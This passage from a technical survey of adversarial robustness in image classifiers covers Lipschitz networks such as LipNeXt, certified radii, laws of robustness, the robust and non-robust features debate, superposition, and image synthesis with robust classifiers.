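which is orthogonal for every square θ. If θ has rows (5, 1) and (1.5, −2), then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). This W sends (3, 4) to (5, 0), and both vectors have length 5. Gradient descent can change θ freely, but every training step has to compute this map and differentiate through it. Convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image, often require Fourier transforms as well. Some methods accept less than exact orthogonality: AOL rescales the columns of θ so that no singular value exceeds 1, and SLL uses a similar rescaling in a layer that also includes the activation and adds back its input.

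A third approach changes the optimizer. It starts from an orthogonal W and multiplies it by another orthogonal matrix at each update. Suppose W = I and the planned update is a matrix A with rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). Adding A to W would give a matrix that stretches every vector by 0.5%. The optimizer instead multiplies W by the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

which here is a rotation by 0.1 radians, with rows (0.995, −0.0998) and (0.0998, 0.995), and preserves length exactly.

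The exponential of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) truncates the series when the update is small. For this update it would stop after the A³/6 term, and the truncation would shrink every vector by about 0.0004%. Such errors accumulate, so *LipNeXt* resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

In all three approaches, a certificate is only as reliable as the computed L. The power method, a common way to estimate a largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification study that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial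 examples within that distance. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, so rounding errors could also affect the true value of L.

### Why a certificate can fall below the true distance

A certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary because the bound on the Lipschitz constant L is loose. This can also happen when L is exact, if the score gap shrinks more slowly than L allows on the way to the boundary.

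A two-class classifier can use a single 1-Lipschitz score f, whose sign gives the prediction and whose absolute value |f(x)| is the certified radius. If f(x) is half of the first coordinate, the decision boundary is where that coordinate is zero, and every certified radius is half the true distance to the boundary. The certificate is exact only if f changes at a rate of 1 along the entire shortest path to the boundary.

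The signed distance to the decision boundary is the distance with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Signed-distance classifiers are networks trained so that their score f approximates this function. Brau and colleagues state that if f is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout a region around the boundary, then f equals the signed distance near the boundary. For images there, a single run of the network gives the length of the minimal perturbation, and the gradient gives its direction.

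Orthogonal layers help because they preserve the length of the gradient as it passes back through them. ReLU can shorten the gradient, since it has zero slope for negative inputs. GroupSort and the absolute value preserve its length, which is one reason 1-Lipschitz networks often use them.

### Why standard attention is not Lipschitz

Transformers represent an input as a list of vectors called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. The weights depend exponentially on dot products between tokens, so the layer multiplies the tokens by weights that also depend on the tokens.

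Suppose that the tokens are single numbers and all the layer's learned matrices equal 1. The output for the first token is then

Σⱼ exp(x₁xⱼ) · xⱼ / Σⱼ exp(x₁xⱼ)

With three tokens 0, t and −t, the weights are equal and the output is 0. If we raise the first token by a small amount h, the output rises by about (1/3 + 2t²/3)h. The rise is about 67h at t = 10 and 6,667h at t = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. If the tokens are bounded, the constant is finite but grows with the square of the bound.

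Some researchers make attention Lipschitz by replacing its dot product with a negative squared distance, though the bound gets worse for longer input sequences. LipsFormer uses a form of cosine similarity, which does not grow with the norms of the token vectors. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues wanted a Lipschitz network that could grow as large as a transformer without using attention. LipNeXt represents an image as a grid of positions with a list of values, called channels, at each. A block processes the grid in five steps:

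1. Add a learned number to every channel at each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one position, with a sixteenth of them going in each of four directions. Values that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a constant to each channel.
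5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

The shift replaces convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with the same wrap-around at the edges, preserves l2 distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. On CIFAR-10, removing the shift reduced clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, while shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%. After the last block, the network takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz, then computes the class scores.

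The table compares LipNeXt with AOL, SLL and BRONet, a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
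| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

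At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, both AOL and SLL do better than LipNeXt, although Hu and colleagues mention only AOL as an exception to LipNeXt's lead. The larger LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger budgets, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With images from a diffusion model added to the training data, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three budgets. BRONet's convolutional layers, also trained with generated images, gave 87.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%. The largest budget, 108/255, is about 0.42, which is below the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget of 0.5.

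On ImageNet, separate networks were trained for budgets of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet, an earlier network, estimates the Lipschitz constants of its layers during training.

| Network | Parameters | Clean (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | not given | not given |
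| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet with about a twentieth of the parameters, although that BRONet used generated images in training. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%. Randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certified 54.3% at the same radius, so the Lipschitz network's certificate is faster and deterministic, but its accuracy is much lower.

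Hu and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes and measured their certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 blocks, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% for the narrowest network to 30.0% for one with sixteen times as many parameters. Each doubling of the parameter count added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. Certified accuracy peaked at 26.9% with 64 blocks and was 26.8% with 128.

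### A law relating smoothness to size

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that a network with k hidden units that fits n data points must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), so fitting the data smoothly would require many parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general law. Let n be the number of training examples, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. With high probability, every function in the class that fits the data well enough has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at least order

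(t/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. The quantities σ and t come from the last of three main assumptions:

- The function depends smoothly on its parameters, and their sizes grow no faster than a polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of distributions that do. This means that on random inputs, the output of any L-Lipschitz function almost always stays within a small multiple of L/√d of its mean.
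- The labels contain noise with variance σ², and the function's mean squared training error is at least t below σ². It must therefore have fitted some of the noise.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the labels are random, each +1 or −1, and fix an L-Lipschitz function before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, its output cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithms, a class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data.

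Fitting the data without a smoothness requirement takes only about n parameters, so a constant L requires d times as many. Bubeck and Sellke show that this bound is nearly the best possible by fitting the data with a sum of n smooth bumps, one at each training input, which takes n(d + 1) parameters.

The limit on parameter size matters, since they also construct a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law. This seems impossible with two layers, because *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. The proof uses the fact that the slope of an L-Lipschitz function can change by at most 2L at a kink, however large the weights. Orthogonal weights in Lipschitz networks meet the size condition automatically, because no entry of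 an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1.

Isoperimetry is a stronger assumption for photographs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop it and obtain a lower bound of order √(n/p) in any norm, including l-infinity. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) has versions for l2 and l-infinity perturbations, so the trade-off is not specific to l2. Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough for smooth fitting, but a weaker lower bound does not prove that smaller networks can succeed. The original law uses squared error instead of a classification loss, though *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites later work that covers common classification losses.

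### Whether the scaling results bear on the law

Bubeck and Sellke estimated how many parameters a robust ImageNet network would need, and called the estimate highly speculative. They took n, the number of training images, as 14 million and assumed that photographs have an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below their number of colour values. This gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They suggested that robust ImageNet classifiers might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

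LipNeXt improves steadily with size, which fits that suggestion, but the estimate is too uncertain to test. The usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, which lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion parameters, a range that includes the largest LipNeXt. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet. With that value, nd is about 51 million, which is below the parameter count of the smallest LipNeXt.

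The units matter even more, because the requirement of nd parameters applies when the inputs fill a region about 1 across. The box of images with colour values from 0 to 1 is √d across, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz on this box has a constant of √d after we shrink the box to diameter 1. Substituting L = √d into p ≥ nd/L² gives p ≥ n, or about 1.28 million parameters for ImageNet. This figure is rough, since photographs occupy only part of the box, but it shows that nd parameters are needed to resist perturbations comparable to the distance between images, which are far larger than 36/255 or even 1.

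The law also concerns how well a network fits its training data, but Hu and colleagues report only test accuracy. Larger networks often classify new images better for reasons unrelated to smoothness. The larger CIFAR-10 network also lost certified accuracy at the bigger budgets through overfitting, which the law does not address. A direct test would hold L fixed and measure training error for several values of n and p.

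## The experiment on robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples come from patterns the classifier learned correctly, whereas the accounts based on high-dimensional geometry and on gradient descent treat them as defects in the classifier. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. If a small perturbation can reverse such a pattern, an attacker can use it to change the prediction.

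### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that over the data its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

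average of [ the minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ well above zero but fails the second. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can perturb an image so that the feature indicates the wrong class.

For a linear feature f(x) = w·x, the worst perturbation of l2 norm ε lowers y · f(x) by ε‖w‖₂. Because the feature is scaled to unit variance, ‖w‖₂ = 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the data in the direction of w. The attack therefore lowers the average of y · f(x) from ρ to ρ − ε/s. If ρ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, a feature with s = 5 still averages 0.2 after the attack, so it is robust. With s = 1, the average drops to −0.2, and the feature predicts the wrong label. Under the l-infinity norm the drop is ε‖w‖₁ instead, so a feature can be robust in one norm but not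 the other.

### A training set built from a robust classifier

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The classifiers were ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer architecture. The l2 budget ε was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, and adversarial training used seven steps of PGD, each of length ε/5.

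Ilyas and colleagues first asked whether ordinary training would produce a robust classifier if only robust features predicted the label. They could not delete features from photographs directly, so they built new images with the help of an l2-robust classifier:

1. Take a training image x with label y, and record the robust classifier's activations in the layer just before the class scores.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
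3. Change this second image by gradient descent until its activations are close to those of x. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
4. Add the result to the new training set with label y.

The random starting image keeps other features from predicting the label. Any pattern the robust classifier ignores should stay roughly as it was in the starting image, whose class is unrelated to y.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they built another training set the same way from an ordinary classifier. All figures are percentages.

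| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust classifier | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary classifier | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, reduced the new network's accuracy by no more than two points. So ordinary training does not always produce a fragile classifier, and robustness also depends heavily on the choice of training images.

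It is less certain that the procedure worked by removing non-robust features. At a budget of 0.5, the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the classifier used to build its images. Those images might also teach a network to imitate the robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results with other architectures, so the networks were not copying the classifier's weights, but they may still have been imitating its responses.

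### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t for each training image and ran 100 steps of PGD on the image to make a normally trained classifier predict t. They kept the perturbation within an l2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 or 3 for Restricted ImageNet, and saved the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, the images look almost unchanged and the labels look wrong.

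They made two versions of this dataset. In the random-label version, t is a random class. In the shifted-label version, t is always the next class in the list, so every CIFAR-10 cat carries the label "deer" and every dog the label "frog". They trained new networks on each version and tested them on ordinary test images with the true labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
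|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy on ordinary test images matters most because those images contain no adversarial perturbations. In the shifted-label version, the training images labelled "frog" show dogs, and only the perturbation connects them with frogs. If the perturbations had just exploited a quirk of the first classifier, the new network would have learned a pattern that doesn't help classify real photographs. But it recognized many real frogs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that real frogs share.

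The shifted labels make this a hard test because they consistently pair the visible content with the wrong class. A network that relied on that content would label every test dog a frog and score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network instead gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%.

When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against an l2-robust classifier, the result reversed. The new network predicted the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. A perturbation of norm 0.5 rarely changes a robust classifier's prediction, so it adds little information about the target class. The network therefore learns from the images' visible content.

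Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy were also fooled more often by the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### The objections in *Distill*

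In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

In one of these comments, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Under random labels, it is at first uncorrelated with the label. But perturbing an image towards "cat" raises the feature slightly, which creates a small correlation that a network can learn from. To measure this, Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% after training on the random-label data, but only 6.81% after training on the shifted-label data.

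Leakage therefore accounts for some of the random-label result, and non-linear robust features might account for more. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, rather than with the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had designed the shifted-label data to deal with leakage. Robust features in that data still indicate the original class, which no longer matches the label, so using them lowers test accuracy. Goh agreed that the shifted-label result is better supported than the random-label one.

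*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that carry no useful features. Nakkiran attacked one ResNet18 with a modified PGD, in which each step lowers that network's loss for the target class and the loss of ten other ResNet18s for the true class. This favours perturbations that fool only the first network. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both these perturbations and standard PGD ones, using an l2 budget of 2.5, five times the original.

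| Perturbation (l2, CIFAR-10) | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | True-label accuracy after training on the examples | Shifted-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified PGD | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified examples fooled the network they were designed to attack almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. Nakkiran concludes that ordinary PGD finds features, but that "bugs" are also abundant.

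He also gave an example in which the data have no vulnerable direction. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its output sharply between similar images. It was still robust after one pass through the training images, before it had fitted their labels.

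Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do that adversarial examples would still exist if every bug were fixed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that networks trained on them do not learn features from them, as Engstrom and colleagues' explanation of transfer would predict.

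Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He observes that for any robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that equals it on every real image and differs only on perturbed ones. Every dataset then has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about the data from the definition. Goh made a related point with "contaminated" features, each the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. The reply concedes that the formal definition admits such cases but argues that the experiment excludes them. An attack on a contaminated feature would reverse only its useless part. The useful part would still point to the original class, so a network trained on the shifted labels would do badly on the test set. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the perturbations themselves contain predictive patterns, which is stronger than what the definition expresses.

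In another comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was simply learning from the old one, as happens when one network trains on another's predictions. Engstrom and colleagues answered that weights cannot pass between different architectures. They added that if the old network passes on its features instead, that is their own hypothesis, because those features would not work on ordinary photographs unless they were useful there.

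*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that even the sceptics failed to refute the original paper's empirical argument and largely extended it. That is a fair assessment of the shifted-label result, though Nakkiran's examples limit what one can infer from it about adversarial examples in general.

### Two Gaussians and two geometries

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to solve analytically. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is normally distributed with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. Ordinary training estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, and the classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

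The covariance Σ of the data defines a geometry in which a change v has Mahalanobis length √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). This length measures v in standard deviations of the data. The attacker's budget limits the l2 length of v, which can differ greatly from its Mahalanobis length.

Let μ = (2, 0.2), and let the two coordinates be independent with standard deviations 2 and 0.2. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so both coordinates predict the label equally well. A perturbation of l2 length 0.4 can reduce the first mean from 2 to 1.6, which only slightly weakens that coordinate's correlation with the label. A perturbation of the same length can change the second mean from 0.2 to −0.2, which reverses the correlation, so the second coordinate is a useful but non-robust feature. The Mahalanobis lengths of these two changes are 0.2 and 2.

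The paper's first theorem gives the damage from this mismatch when the attacker pays a penalty C for perturbation size. If s₁ to s_d are the variances along the axes of the covariance, the loss rises in proportion to

Σᵢ ( C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1) )² − d

where C must exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance. (The theorem as printed penalizes the l2 norm, but this formula follows from a penalty on its square.) For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when all the variances are equal, because Mahalanobis length is then just a rescaled l2 length. With C = 50, the variances 4 and 0.04 from the example give 3.01, while two variances of 2.02 give only 0.04.

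Adversarial training leaves the estimate of μ unchanged but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

where λ falls as the budget grows. This inflates small variances far more, in proportion, than large ones. In the example, λ = 10 corresponds to a typical perturbation length of 0.24:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variances | 4 and 0.04 | 4.20 and 0.186 |
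| Weights on the two coordinates | 0.50 and 5.00 | 0.48 and 1.07 |
| Angle between the gradient and μ | 79° | 60° |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy under l2 perturbations of 0.24 | 71% | 82% |

The adversarially trained classifier treats the second coordinate as noisier than it is and relies on it less. This reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because the coordinate does predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues give another example without this trade-off, in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds it.

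The gradient of the score also turns towards μ, the direction that separates the class means. The paper gives this as one reason why the gradients of robust classifiers look more meaningful to people. Its theorem covers only the least favourable direction of μ, for which the angle between the gradient and μ falls from 79° to 66° in this example. In more than two dimensions, the angle does not necessarily shrink for every μ. The covariance formula holds for small budgets and is simplified so that the perturbation's length can vary around ε, which makes no difference in the limit of high dimension.

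These results depend on the l2 norm. The term 1/λ adds the same amount to every variance because an l2 ball extends equally far in all directions. If the attacker's region were an ellipsoid shaped like the data's covariance, there would be no mismatch. An l-infinity cube extends farther in some directions than in others, so it would give a different formula.

The definitions and the two dataset experiments also work with other norms, although the set of non-robust features may change. Nakkiran also ran the shifted-label experiment with ordinary l-infinity PGD at 8/255. The new network gave the true label for 23.7% of test images, still well above chance, and the shifted label for 40.4%. His l2 figures were 33.2% and 27.3% respectively, but the two budgets are not equivalent.

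### Superposition

The work on features shows which patterns in the data make a classifier vulnerable, but not how a network represents them. Many researchers who study the internals of networks assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more than n features if their directions overlap slightly and few are active at once. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and coauthors studied this arrangement, called superposition, in small artificial networks and suggested that it might cause adversarial examples.

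Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. A later layer that reads off feature j gets

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is called interference. It is small on ordinary inputs because most activations are zero. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that their contributions add up. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.05 contributes 0.005 per feature and raises the reading by 0.5 in total. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the same kind of accumulation, over pixels instead of stored features.

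Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features were active. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each with a one-step l2 perturbation of 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training against the same attack reduced the number of stored features.

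Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but the errors would also shrink if adversarial training made a network discard information. Its activations would then be simpler and easier to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlapped less.

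Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, turned to classification. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The correct class can therefore be recomputed after any perturbation. A linear network squeezes the input into m dimensions with a matrix W_e and scores class c with a vector w_c. To raise class B's score against class A's as much as possible, an l2 attacker should choose

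δ proportional to W_eᵀ(w_B − w_A)

Perturbations found by l2 PGD with a budget of 0.2 had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the direction is the perpendicular to a linear classifier's decision boundary, and a working attack should find it with or without interference.

Their experiments on the degree of compression are more informative. With m = k, the network could give every class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct class. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as k increased. Compression also affected transfer. When the input features were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated,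 the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores and attacked them with a budget of 2/255, presumably in l-infinity. They measured how well the overlaps between class vectors predicted an attack's effect on the scores of all classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between class vectors cannot be the main cause there, although earlier layers might contain superposition. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

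Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two explanations. He used the same 100-to-20 reconstruction networks and the same l2 attack as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the input features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2, to represent non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops representing non-robust features and so has fewer features to store.

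The design makes this outcome likely. An attack budget of 10% of the average input norm is about 0.9 to 1.4, several times the largest value a weak feature can take. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the loss, because the loss is a squared error and errors in a feature 30 times smaller count 900 times less. In photographs, by contrast, non-robust features can be faint and still predict the label well, as the shifted-label experiment showed. Elimadi acknowledges that reconstruction in a toy network only approximates classification.

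Superposition and non-robust features each explain adversarial examples that the other does not. The two-Gaussian classifier has as many dimensions as features and no superposition, yet a small l2 perturbation can fool it. In the task that Stevinson and colleagues designed, the same data produced adversarial examples in compressed networks and none in uncompressed ones, so the data alone did not cause them. Superposition can complete the features account by explaining how a network can incorrectly represent features that are themselves robust.

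Superposition does not yet explain the shifted-label result. A robust feature read with interference is much like one of Goh's contaminated features, and training on images in which an attack changed only the interference should not help a new network classify real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering patterns are themselves combinations of useful features. If so, a network trained on the perturbed images should do better on ordinary test images when its features are arranged like those of the attacked network. Researchers could test this by repeating the shifted-label experiment with networks whose superposition they control.

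## What people see in images made with l2-robust classifiers

Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on non-robust features, so an attacker has to change the features it still relies on, which people can often recognize. If an attack with a large l2 budget pushes a robust classifier towards the class "bird", the image often starts to look like a bird. The same attack on an ordinary classifier adds what looks like noise.

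### Perturbations far beyond the training budget

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value in an image. The gradient looked like noise for ordinarily trained networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones. They then ran PGD on both kinds of network with an l2 budget much larger than the one used in training. Images perturbed using the robust networks looked like another class, while those perturbed using the ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals. The paper shows examples of these images, but the team did not test how other people would classify them.

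Every network got the same budget, so the difference must come from the direction of the perturbation. The two-Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues shows how this can happen. Its class means are μ = (2, 0.2) and −μ, which are 4.02 apart, so a move of that length along μ turns the average example of one class into the average of the other. A move of the same length along the ordinarily trained classifier's gradient changes the first coordinate by only 0.4 and the second by 4.0, which is 20 times the second coordinate's standard deviation. The classifier assigns the resulting point to the new class with a high score, but the point resembles neither class. Adversarial training turns the gradient towards μ, so a step of the same length along it ends closer to real examples of the other class.

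Tsipras and colleagues used a different model, with an l-infinity attacker, to show which features a robust classifier keeps. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d other features has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3/√d in the label's direction. The average of these weak features predicts the label more than 99% of the time, but an l-infinity attacker can reverse all their means by shifting each feature by 6/√d, which is tiny when d is large. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the first feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

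This ranking would reverse under an l2 attack, because shifting all the weak features by 6/√d takes a perturbation of length 6, while flipping the strong feature takes one of length 2. The norm used in training can therefore affect which features count as robust, and so which ones appear in the images.

### Generating pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the effect into a method for making images. To generate a picture of class y:

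1. Fit a normal distribution to the training images of class y, using their average and the covariance of their colour values. For 224 by 224 images, shrink the images by a factor of four first.
2. Draw a random sample from this distribution, enlarge it if necessary, and use it as the starting image.
3. Run 60 steps of PGD to lower the robust classifier's loss for class y, keeping the image within an l2 distance ε of the starting image.

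The classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with seven steps of PGD per image. The table lists the l2 budgets for training and for making images.

| Work | Dataset | Training budget | Budget for making images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | MNIST | 1.5 | 4 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 |
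| Santurkar and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | ImageNet | 3 | 40 |

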